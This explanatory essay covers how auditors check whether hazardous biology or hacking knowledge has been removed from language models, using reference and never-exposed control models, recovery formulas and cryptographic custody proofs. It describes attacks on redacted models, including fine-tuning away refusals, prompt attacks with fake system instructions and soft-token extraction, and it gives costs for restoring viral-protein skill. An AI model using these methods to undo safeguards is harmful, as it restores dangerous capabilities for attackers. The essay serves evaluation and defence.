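# Who should hold the unredacted models needed to check that dangerous knowledge has been removed from AI

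## How dangerous knowledge is removed from a model, and what a reference model is

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to continue a piece of text. The weights contain everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model on their own machines without anyone's permission.

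Developers set the weights in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across a vast set of documents, and the training program adjusts the weights after each batch to improve its predictions slightly. Most of the model's factual knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a polite assistant. Other people use it to specialise a model or to undo changes the developer made.

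The large collections of documents used to train AI models include a good deal of virology, chemistry and computer security, and the useful parts are hard to separate from the dangerous ones. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) observe in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons. Some developers therefore try to make a redacted model, one that has lost the hazardous knowledge or never acquired it.

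Checking whether the removal worked is difficult. A wrong answer to a question about pathogens may mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the model was never good at such questions. The natural way to tell is to put the same question to a reference model, which matches the redacted model as closely as possible but still has the hazardous knowledge. The reference model is what the developer was trying to keep out of circulation, so someone has to decide who, if anyone, holds it.

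### Not knowing and not telling

The standard safeguards on commercial models leave dangerous knowledge in the weights. Developers fine-tune a model to decline certain requests and add classifiers, separate programs that block suspicious prompts and answers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), those two products are the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5, it explained that a less capable model would answer queries on some topics.

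A gate works for as long as the developer runs the model. Someone who steals the weights can leave the classifiers out and fine-tune the refusals away. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, note that attackers can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer. Ignorance ought to hold up better, and the companion blog post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, gives the intuition: a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. (EleutherAI is a nonprofit research lab.)

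### Three routes to a redacted model

Data filtering leaves hazardous material out of the training data so that the model does not learn it. O'Brien and colleagues give one of the few detailed public accounts. They used a language model to list telltale terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, and treated any training document with at least two of those terms as suspect. Their strictest filter dropped every suspect document, which removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining set. A less strict version used a small text classifier in the last phase of training to review the suspect documents and readmit the harmless ones. The filtered models, with 6.9 billion weights each, scored at about chance on the harder of two tests of biothreat knowledge and substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject. The models could still use hazardous facts supplied in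 a prompt.

A filtered training run produces only a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues had a reference model only because they trained another model on unfiltered data, with the same architecture and the same amount of text. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, also trained their models in pairs, and added examples from a larger pool to the filtered set so that both models saw the same number. On multiple-choice questions about weapons-related science, the filtered model scored 30.8 percent, which means very little without the unfiltered model's score of 33.7 percent. Blind guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter had removed about a third of what the model knew beyond guesswork.

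Few developers outside research papers have shown such a pair. OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), mentions filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge, but in the same article the EleutherAI researcher Stella Biderman complains that the big companies reveal almost nothing about how they filter. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out the viruses that infect plants, animals and other eukaryotes. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that it is unknown how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, which is why they trained their own unfiltered twins. The missing comparison matters because developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights to everybody, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining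 data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

A second full pretraining run is very expensive for the largest models. A cheaper substitute, which Roland and colleagues call model branching, is to fine-tune a copy of the filtered model on the missing material. The result is only an approximate reference model, because it learned the hazardous subject late and separately instead of alongside everything else. Anyone with the redacted weights and the right documents can attempt the same fine-tuning, so auditors care about recovery cost, the computing needed to bring a redacted model up to the reference model's level.

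In unlearning, the developer trains a model on unfiltered data and then alters it so that it loses some of what it knew. One family of methods runs training in reverse on the hazardous text, making the model less and less likely to produce it. Another scrambles the signals inside the network whenever the hazardous subject comes up. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) sorts these and several other techniques by intent and argues that most of them change a model's output without removing what it learned in training. Experiments give this view considerable support. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used biology as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and measured how much biology text it took to restore the lost performance by fine-tuning. A model treated with a widely used unlearning method recovered after 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while models trained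 on filtered data needed between 85 and 92 million.

Unlearning has weaknesses as a safeguard, but it always starts from a model that can serve as the reference. This original has the same architecture as the altered model, the same training history up to the alteration, and all of the hazardous knowledge. The developer doesn't have to build it separately, and must delete it to avoid keeping a dangerous copy.

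The remaining route confines the hazardous knowledge to weights that the developer can delete. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of the network before training begins. When an example is labeled hazardous, their program adjusts only the reserved weights. When an example is known to be harmless, the program switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Examples with no clear label adjust weights throughout the network, as in ordinary training. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights by setting them to zero.

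This method is attractive because it tolerates bad labels. When a filter misses a hazardous document, the whole model learns from it. With this method, what the model learns from a missed document tends to collect in the reserved part, along with the rest of the subject, and is removed with it. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 254 million weights, tiny by commercial standards, trained on English Wikipedia. It gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing biology knowledge and preserving general knowledge, but learning the general knowledge took about 6 percent more computing. Roland and colleagues have since built a version with a removable module for each hazardous subject.

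With deletable parameters, a single training run produces both models. The complete network is the reference model, and the same network with the reserved part set to zero is the redacted model. Maiwald and colleagues count this as an advantage over filtering, since a developer could offer the complete model to trusted users. Any developer who keeps the complete model therefore has a reference model, even if they didn't keep it for an audit.

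### Forgetting a subject and forgetting a document

Cao and Yang coined the word "unlearning" in 2015 for the forgetting of particular data, according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). This older meaning still causes confusion. Privacy law prompted most of the early work. European data protection rules give people a right to be forgotten, but if a company has already trained a model on someone's records, deleting the records leaves their influence in the weights. Researchers therefore looked for ways to make a model behave as if it had never seen those records, without the expense of retraining it.

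Hazardous knowledge poses a different problem. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish "untraining" from "unlearning". Let *D* be the training data, *S* the examples someone has asked the developer to remove, and *S*-full every example in *D* that expresses the same concept as *S*. Untraining aims for the model that would have resulted from training on *D* without *S*, while unlearning aims for the model that would have resulted from training on *D* without *S*-full.

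Suppose *S* is a single paper on how a virus spreads through the air. Even if *S* is perfectly removed from a model, the model may still explain the method because it was also trained on forty other papers that describe it. That is a success for an author who wanted the paper removed, but a total failure for a biosecurity auditor. The two goals coincide if *S* already contains every relevant example, but Triantafillou and colleagues concede that it may be impossible in practice to list all of those examples (*S*-full).

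Safety researchers mostly use "machine unlearning" to mean making a trained model lose a body of knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates removing the influence of training data from suppressing a model's outputs. Yoon and colleagues draw much the same distinction, but they would reserve the term for removing the influence of a specified set of data, using other names for the rest. The terminology is unsettled, so "successful unlearning" in a paper may mean any of these things.

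The word "reference" can also mislead because it has two nearly opposite meanings here. It can mean a model that still has the hazardous knowledge, but Yoon and colleagues use it for a model retrained *without* the unwanted data. An auditor needs both models, and a clearer name for the retrained one is the never-exposed control.

### Three models for comparison

A hypothetical example shows what each comparison model contributes. Suppose a company trains a model, Heron, on all the data it can find, including virology. It then uses unlearning to produce a redacted Heron, adds refusals, and releases the result. An auditor asks the redacted Heron 100 four-option questions about making viruses more transmissible. It declines 90 and answers 3 of the other 10 correctly.

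So far the auditor has learned nothing about what the model knows. The company can supply a *safeguard-free variant*, which has the refusals and filters switched off. This variant of the redacted Heron answers all 100 questions and gets 34 right, where guessing would give about 25. The extra nine correct answers might come from remaining hazardous knowledge, or equally from what any model with a decent grasp of ordinary biology can work out.

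To separate those explanations, the auditor needs the *never-exposed control*, a comparable Heron trained from scratch without the virology papers. If the control also scores 34, the redacted model looks like one that was never trained on the papers. If the control scores 26, some of the knowledge has survived in the redacted model. A score of 5 from the redacted model would also be suspicious, because a model that simply lacked the knowledge would not score that far below guessing. Yoon and colleagues make the related complaint that current tests often treat a lower score as better even when blanket refusal produced it.

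The *reference model* is the original Heron, before unlearning. With its refusals turned off, it scores 71. The auditor now knows that the questions measure something, that the redaction removed most of it, and what score an attacker would have to regain for the redaction to count as undone.

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, uses **w** for the original model, **w′** for the altered one and **w\*** for the one that never saw the data. It has no symbol for safeguard-free variants, because switching off refusals is a separate operation that a developer can perform on any of the three. A safeguard-free variant of a well-redacted model should be fairly harmless, but one made from an unredacted model is about as dangerous as a model can be. Developers do make such models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025)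 records an Anthropic trial in which small groups had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, some with only basic internet resources and some also with "Claude with safeguards removed".

How much of this comes free depends on the route.

| Route | Reference model | Never-exposed control |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | None, unless the developer trains an unfiltered twin or fine-tunes the knowledge back in | The redacted model is nearly one itself, apart from whatever the filter missed |
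| Unlearning | The original model | None, unless the developer retrains without the material |
| Deletable parameters | The complete network, before deletion | None, unless the developer also runs a filtered training |

The right-hand column poses little security problem, because a never-exposed control has no hazardous knowledge to steal. It is only expensive.

### Custody and access

Custody of a model means holding a copy of its weights and deciding who may use it. Access means being allowed to query, inspect or alter a model that somebody else holds. A biomedical laboratory that Anthropic approves for Mythos gets access. It can send questions and receive answers, and Anthropic can cut it off at any time. With broader access, an auditor might read the model's internal signals or fine-tune it on the custodian's machines without taking a copy.

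Research groups have made opposite choices about custody. O'Brien and colleagues published the weights of their unfiltered baseline, in effect giving everyone custody. Their model was small, and they had tested it on proxy questions that are harmless in themselves. Maiwald and colleagues worked with proteins from real viruses and released none of their weights. Publication and theft are irreversible because nobody can recall a copied file, but a custodian can withdraw access in a moment.

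An auditor can learn more by comparing a redacted model with a reference model if the reference is otherwise similar and retains more of the hazardous knowledge. The most useful reference model is therefore also the most dangerous if stolen, because the thief would have a working model with all of that knowledge.

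## What an auditor can measure with a reference model

With a reference model, an auditor can measure how much of the lost knowledge an attack recovers, because the reference model's score shows what full recovery would be. With only the redacted model, the auditor can record the score before and after the attack, but cannot tell whether a rise of ten points is a tenth of the lost knowledge or all of it.

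### The steps of an audit

The auditor first gives the reference model the test questions. If the original Heron cannot answer a question about virus transmission, a wrong answer from the redacted Heron is no evidence that the unlearning did anything, so the auditor should drop the question. But a model can also answer correctly by luck. One that knows 60 of the answers on a four-option test of 100 questions will guess about ten more correctly. If the auditor keeps those 70 questions, a second model with the same knowledge will guess right on only two or three of the ten guessed questions, and will seem to have forgotten the others. The auditor can avoid this by selecting the questions with the options in one order and scoring both models with the options in another.

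Both models then answer the same questions in the same format, with their safeguards off. The format can change the result. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested public models that other researchers had put through unlearning to remove knowledge of hacking. The Chinese outlet 新智元 gives the figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). When the models had to pick a letter from A to D, some scored close to 25 percent, no better than guessing. When Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers, 14 of the 23 models ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had got right. Some of those answers may be guessable from general knowledge, but the letter test clearly made the removal look more effective than it was.

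The auditor should also ask both models harmless questions, because a broken model will fail to answer hazardous ones too. Ko, Just and Fleming (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found that unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies in up to 98.7 percent of test cases that the original model could answer.

The auditor next tests the model against attacks. Prompting attacks change only the prompt. The attacker rephrases the question, claims to be a researcher, asks the model to play a character, or starts the answer and lets the model finish. Fine-tuning attacks change the weights, so they require a copy of the model or permission to train it on the custodian's machines. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) tried both kinds on unlearned models and found fine-tuning substantially stronger, so an auditor who tests only prompts will underestimate what someone who stole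 the model could do.

After each attack the auditor repeats the test and works out how far the model has climbed back:

*share recovered = (score after attack − redacted score) / (reference score − redacted score)*

Suppose a few hours of fine-tuning raise the redacted Heron's score from 34 to 60. The reference model scored 71, so the attack has recovered (60 − 34) / (71 − 34), or about 70 percent, of the points lost to redaction. A share of 0 means the attack recovered nothing, and a share of 1 means the redacted model does as well as the original on this test. Recovery compute is the least computing needed to bring this share to 1. Nobody can try every attack, so any measured value is an upper limit, and a cleverer attacker might need less.

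The formula is unreliable when the gap between the two models is narrow. In Anthropic's filtering experiment the models scored 33.7 and 30.8 percent, so a one-point error in the score after an attack would shift the share by a third. With 100 questions, chance alone typically moves a score near 30 percent by four or five points. An auditor would need about 4,000 questions to reduce the random error in the difference between two such scores to about one point.

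### Viruses and protein models

In October 2026 Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, published a case in which every term of the formula is known. They used ESM-2, a design for protein language models. Such a model treats a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns by filling in hidden letters. The models are small enough for a research team to train many times. The team trained them at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on a public collection of about 50 million sequences, with and without the viral ones. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 percent of the collection. Another removed only the viral proteins, which made up 0.9 percent.

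One test was the training task. The researchers hid one amino acid at a time, took the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right one, and averaged the results over the protein. A lower score is better, but the recovery formula still works because its numerator and denominator both change sign. In another test, the models predicted how mutations alter a protein, and the researchers used rank correlation to compare the models' ranking of the mutations with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

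Removing the viral proteins lowered the correlation on viral mutations by 0.068 at 650 million weights and by 0.124 at 3 billion. The drop was not statistically significant at the smaller sizes. The filtered and unfiltered models performed nearly the same on non-viral proteins.

An auditor needs the unfiltered twins to interpret this trend. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the filtered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.071, while the unfiltered model's rose by 0.196, so the filter prevented almost two thirds of the improvement. An auditor with only the filtered models would have seen them get better at viruses as they grew, and might have decided that the filter was failing.

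An average over all viruses also hides large differences between families. At 3 billion weights, filtering lowered the score by 0.342 on the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 on the family that includes influenza. On the fill-in task, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5 percent of the total drop among the families with enough test sequences. They were also the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. More generally, the largest filtered models dropped most on the families where their unfiltered counterparts had scored highest, so an auditor has to check the reference model's score before interpreting a small drop.

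To measure recovery, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 missing viral sequences and recorded how much compute each model needed to match its unfiltered counterpart. They measured compute in exaFLOPs, each equal to a billion billion arithmetic operations. They scored most of the models every 500 steps, so each compute figure is an interval between two checkpoints.

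| Weights in the model | Recovery on the fill-in task (exaFLOPs) | Recovery on mutation effects (exaFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive recovery, for a model with 3 billion weights, works out to 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100, a standard data-center chip. At 4 dollars an hour, that is 47 to 79 dollars. The whole fine-tuning run used about 0.4 percent as much text as the original training.

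A filter that anyone can undo for 80 dollars is a weak barrier, and it may be weaker for the viruses that matter most. The table's figure for the model with 650 million weights comes from viruses that infect bacteria and from unclassified ones. On a group of officially listed dangerous pathogens, the same model recovered its skill with 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs of compute. These prices exclude the work of finding and cleaning the data, which is easy for proteins because most of the data is public, but may be hard for other subjects. The cost also rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. However, they trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

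One of their side experiments shows how the formula can mislead even with an authentic reference. They fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of *non-viral* proteins, which the filter had never excluded, and its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closes 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score, which must therefore have been about 0.257. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two shrank only from about 0.116 to 0.091, or by roughly a fifth. Most of the apparent recovery was general improvement that also occurred in the unfiltered model. An auditor who can only query the reference model could not have discovered this, because the check requires fine-tuning that model as well.

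An auditor cannot do this calculation for Evo 2 because it has no unfiltered twin. According to Maiwald and colleagues, other researchers have fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing viral genomes and improved some of its hazardous abilities. That improvement is the numerator, but the denominator is unknown, so the auditor can't tell whether fine-tuning restored most of what the filter removed or a small part of it.

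### Two hundred fictional authors

Measuring prompting attacks also requires a reference model. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) compares six unlearning methods on a model with about 3 billion weights. Microsoft Research, which took part with the University of Massachusetts Amherst, presented the work in November as *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). The researchers used a standard set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, so the model could not have learned about them elsewhere. They first fine-tuned the model on all 200 authors, which gave them a reference model in the sense used here. They then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

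Several methods did extremely well on Forget Quality, the usual measure, which compares the unlearned model's behavior with that of a model trained only on the remaining authors and runs from 0 to 1. (The paper calls this second model the "reference model", but it is a never-exposed control.) The two methods that only add material to the prompt fell almost to zero when they had to hide 20 authors, so Gupta and colleagues attacked only the four methods that alter the weights. These four scored between 0.765 and 0.999 when they had two authors to forget.

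For the attack, another language model took 40 questions about the two forgotten authors and wrote prompts in eight styles, such as false claims of authority, fake system instructions and sentences to complete. It rewrote the prompts that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. The average success rates against the four methods were 72.8, 74.7, 75.3 and 84.3 percent.

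Those figures mean little without the attack's success rate against the model before any unlearning, which was 87.5 percent. A persistent attacker and a lenient judge might get 75 percent with any model. The attack misses about one time in eight even when the knowledge is certainly present. Compared with that baseline, the best of the four methods lowered the success rate by only 14.7 points, and the worst lowered it by 3.2.

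Gupta and colleagues did not report the same attack on a model that had never seen the two authors, so we don't know how much leakage the judge would find in a model with nothing to leak. Their main example of recovered knowledge is the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The unlearned model correctly replied that he was born in Kuwait City, but a model that had never heard of him might well guess the same from his surname. The reply that Basil is male also counted as a clear leak. When one of the researchers checked ten replies by hand, the automatic judge was wrong on three. In one of these, the model had invented an architect father and a journalist mother for an author whose parents were a florist and a game developer, and the judge gave it 0.739 for leakage.

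Some of the recovered answers certainly come from surviving knowledge, since no model would produce by chance the fact that the same author had won the Prix Goncourt. But a never-exposed model might score 10 percent under this attack, or it might score 50. If it scored 10, most of the 72.8 percent must be surviving knowledge, and the unlearning would look much worse than if it scored 50. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) handles this better by reporting results for both the original model and a model retrained without the forgotten authors. It attacked seven unlearning methods with 40 questions from the same collection.

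### Attacks that supply the answer

When an attack is strong enough to put the answer into the model, auditors need the control model that was never exposed to the dangerous knowledge. The soft-token attack is the clearest example. A language model converts each piece of a prompt into a long list of numbers before processing it. An ordinary attacker can use only the lists that correspond to real pieces of text. Someone with full access to the weights can append a few lists of arbitrary numbers, called soft tokens, and adjust them little by little until the model produces a chosen answer. The attacker must already know that answer, because the procedure works by raising its probability.

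Researchers had used this attack to show that unlearned models still contained what they were supposed to have lost. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the fictional authors with seven unlearning methods and two base models. On Meta's Llama 2, the attack needed an average of 2.95 soft tokens to extract an answer from a model trained on the authors, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning. It needed 3.07 to extract the same answers from the plain Llama 2, which had never been trained on the authors. The differences were well within chance. Without the result from the plain model, an auditor would conclude that all seven methods had failed.

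The attack could even make a model produce text that no model has ever learned. Chen, Xu and colleagues got the model to produce 150 random characters with one soft token and more than 400 with ten. The soft tokens themselves carry the information, so the attack brings the share in the recovery formula to 1 for any model and is useless as a test of removal.

Fine-tuning can do the same thing less obviously. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that some tests introduce so much new information that they re-teach the model, and recommends keeping such information to a minimum. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by fine-tuning the unlearned model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then testing it on other facts of the same kind that nobody could infer from the first set. If the model recovers the second set too, those facts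 must have remained in its weights. 新智元 reports that accuracy returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning.

That 88 percent is a share of the original's total accuracy, while the formula gives the share of the lost accuracy that an attack recovers. The redacted Heron scores 34 and the original scores 71, so the redacted model already has 48 percent of the original's accuracy before anyone attacks it. If an attack raised it to 88 percent of the original's accuracy, it would score about 62, and the share recovered would be 77 percent.

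Whether re-teaching spoils an audit depends on what the auditor wants to know. A biosecurity official may want to know how much a thief would have to spend to make a stolen redacted model dangerous. The thief is free to use textbooks, so the auditor should be too, and the protein study is right to fine-tune on the missing sequences. If the claim under test is that the unlearning removed the knowledge, the auditor has to separate what survived from what the attack put in. With all three models, this is simple. Give each the same attack and compute:

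*surviving share = (redacted − control) / (reference − control), all scored after the attack*

Suppose the fine-tuning that lifted the redacted Heron to 60 also lifts the never-exposed control to 50 and the reference model to 75. The surviving share is (60 − 50) / (75 − 50), or 40 percent. The earlier figure of 70 percent still correctly measures how far a thief would get, but a good part of that gain came from new learning. With the soft-token attack, all three models would reach 100 and the share would be zero over zero, which is correctly undefined because the attack gives no basis for distinguishing the models.

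### Proving that the reference model is genuine

These calculations are valid only if the model labeled "reference" is the one from which the developer removed the knowledge. A substitute can bias the result in either direction. The redacted Heron scored 60 after the attack, which is a 70 percent recovery measured against the true reference score of 71. If the company supplies a different model that scores 90, perhaps because of extra training in virology, the share recovered falls to 46 percent. The redaction then looks more robust than it is, and since the attack may never reach 90, the auditor might report that no affordable attack undoes it.

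A substitute that scores only 62 instead raises the share to 93 percent, which makes the redaction look ineffective. A company that has already released the original could still benefit from using a weak substitute, because it makes the original appear to have contained little dangerous knowledge. A weak substitute also distorts the choice of questions, since the auditor discards any that the reference model cannot answer. These could include the most hazardous questions, and the redacted model would then not be tested on them.

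This can happen by accident, because a large training run leaves many saved versions of a model and an engineer may pull the wrong one from the archive a year later. The mismatch would matter even more for audits that compare the two models' internal signals, as Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) did in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* with models before and after unlearning.

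A cryptographic fingerprint lets an auditor detect whether the reference model has been replaced with a different one. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single weight changes the string completely, and there is no known practical way to construct a different file with the same string. Before removing anything, the developer computes the fingerprint of the complete model and registers it with an outside body that records the date. The auditor later recomputes the fingerprint from the file provided and checks that it matches the registered one. The register can be public because the fingerprint reveals none of the model's knowledge.

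A fingerprint shows only that a file has not changed since registration. A company could register a file full of zeros and keep it faithfully for years. Someone independent therefore has to examine the model when the company registers it, for instance by running the test questions and recording the scores beside the fingerprint. The auditor also needs evidence that the redacted model came from this original, and here the three routes to redaction differ a lot:

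- With deletable parameters, the check is exact. The auditor sets the reserved weights of the registered model to zero and computes the fingerprint of the result, which should equal that of the redacted model if the developer made no other changes.
- With unlearning, the auditor can repeat the developer's procedure on the registered original. Small rounding differences between runs on large clusters of chips usually prevent an exact match, so the auditor has to judge whether the result is close enough.
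- With data filtering, the reference model comes from a separate training run and there is nothing to derive. The auditor has to rely on training records and on fingerprints of the two datasets.

Fine-tuning the reference model to stop refusing changes its weights, so the version without safeguards will never match the registered fingerprint. The auditor should start from the file that does match, then either watch the custodian remove the refusals or remove them personally.

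A dispute about the redaction may arise years after registration, and an auditor will want to know in the meantime that the reference model still exists. Recomputing the whole fingerprint requires an inspector to trust whoever reads the file. A proof of retention, which cryptographers usually call a proof of retrievability, avoids this. In a simple version, the developer cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block, and then combines the hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, until one remains. This last hash is the fingerprint. Every few months the inspector names some blocks at random. The custodian returns them with the neighboring hashes, and the inspector checks that they combine to give the registered fingerprint. If 1 percent of the blocks were missing, 460 random requests would have a 99 percent chance of revealing the loss. An encoding that spreads each piece of the file over many blocks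 protects against smaller losses. For a dangerous model, the custodian would want a more elaborate version that proves possession without handing over any blocks.

These proofs have an advantage over sending the model to an inspector because they create no additional copy of the weights. But a custodian could keep the genuine file on one machine and run the audit on another that holds a substitute, so the auditor must confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the model answering the questions. The proofs also can't show whether anyone else has a copy of the file.

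## The case for keeping no dangerous copy

No custodian can prove that nobody has copied a file. A developer who deletes the reference model, or never makes one, doesn't have to prove this, because there is no model to steal. Every other arrangement depends on locks, staff and software working every day for years, and the consequences of a single failure can't be undone.

An auditor can manage without much of what the reference model provides, which strengthens the case for keeping no dangerous copy. The reference model's main use is to show what share of the lost knowledge an attack recovers. A biosecurity official may care less about that share than about whether the redacted model, after the best available attack, can help someone make a pathogen. If virologists read the attacked model's answers and find them useless, it hardly matters whether the attack recovered 10 or 30 percent of the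 lost knowledge. The control model, which was never exposed to the dangerous knowledge, is harmless, so anyone can keep it. The developer can also test the original model before deleting it and keep the scores.

A developer's claim that no dangerous copy exists is easiest for outsiders to believe if it filtered the training data and never trained a second model on the unfiltered data. With unlearning or deletable parameters, the dangerous model once existed, along with backups and versions saved during training, and outsiders must take the developer's word that all of them are gone. A custodian can prove it has a file by answering questions about it, but failing to answer doesn't prove that it lacks the file.

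Whether deletion is a good bargain depends on how well other evidence can replace the comparison.

### Evidence from the training run

A developer who filtered a model's training data can let an inspector search the documents that were kept. The inspector never has to handle the removed material, so the search adds little risk. But nobody can read hundreds of billions of words, and automatic searches miss things. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from training data as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their best classifier for individual tokens had an F1 score of 0.894, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms.

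The inspector also needs to know that these documents, and no others, produced the model. The developer can show this with a training log, made by regularly saving the weights during training and recording which batch of examples was used at each step. A verifier then repeats some of the steps and checks that the results match the saved weights, allowing for small rounding errors. Computer scientists call this proof of learning.

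Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed how a developer could fake the removal of a record. Each training step changes the weights by the average of the updates computed from the examples in a batch, and two different batches can produce almost the same average. A company that has promised to remove someone's record from its model can therefore leave the model unchanged and edit the training log, replacing each batch that contains the record with another that produces nearly the same step. The edited log passes the check. The final weights can't prove deletion either, because the same weights could have come from training with or without the record.

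Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits, and found substitute batches by sampling at random and keeping the best. With 1,000 images in a batch, the distance between the weights after the substitute step and the recorded weights was about a millionth. Honest recomputation may be more accurate still. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the ordinary rounding noise and found that the errors of existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who sets a strict tolerance would catch them. They also conjecture, but haven't proved, that perfect forgeries may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

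The argument about final weights applies to deleting data, not to removing a capability. Whether a record was deleted is a question about the model's history, which can't be settled by examining the weights. A biosecurity official wants to know what the model can do, and two models with identical weights can do exactly the same things, even if they were trained differently. If the redacted Heron can explain how to make a virus more transmissible, it is still dangerous, even if a log shows that it never saw a virology paper.

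Forging a log should also be harder when the developer has to hide a whole subject. The mathematical proof by Thudi and colleagues assumes that the original and substitute examples come from the same distribution. In their experiment with images of digits, forgeries still worked reasonably well when the substitutes came from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, but a random thousand would include every digit. A company hiding its use of virology papers would have to reproduce their effect with batches of recipes and court judgments, which is more like teaching a network to recognise sevens without showing it any. Thudi and colleagues did not test a forgery of that kind, so the added difficulty is plausible but has not been measured.

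A more serious weakness of process evidence is that even a perfect training log does not guarantee that a model lacks the dangerous knowledge, so an auditor still has to test it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. A model might likewise learn some of a hazardous subject from a few passages the developer missed. The retained data may also contain information correlated with what was removed. For this reason, *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) does not treat a model as a gold standard even if it was retrained without the unwanted data.

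With unlearning, the log defeats the purpose of deletion because it includes the version saved just before unlearning began. That version is the reference model, and the verifier needs it to repeat the next step. A zero-knowledge proof might avoid this, since it shows cryptographically that a computation followed stated rules without revealing the data or weights involved. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies the idea to unlearning and adds defences against two published methods of forging batches. In principle, a developer could produce such a proof, delete the original model, and let others check the proof years later. But the proof would establish only that the developer ran a particular unlearning procedure, and Deeb and Roger's fine-tuning experiments suggest that such procedures can leave most of the knowledge in place.

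### Predicting from small models

Another option is to train small models in pairs, filtered and unfiltered, and use the trend to estimate how a full-size reference model would perform. A small unfiltered model knows too little to be worth stealing. Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and found that the models' skill at predicting medical text changed predictably with size, which gives some support for extrapolating.

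The effect of filtering also changes with model size. Rathi and Radford asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model on medical text. Their largest model, trained with the medical tokens removed, did no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Both kinds of filter were less effective on smaller models, so an auditor who applied a small model's result directly to a large one would underestimate the filter's effect.

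An auditor can correct for a steady trend, and among the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained, the larger ones also lost more to filtering. But the two studies found opposite trends in recovery. Larger medical models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to catch up with their unfiltered counterparts, while larger protein models needed more. The difference may come from how the models were trained, since Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text and Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Someone extrapolating to a commercial model a hundred times larger would still have to guess which trend applied, and whether the redaction looked easy or hard to undo would depend on that guess.

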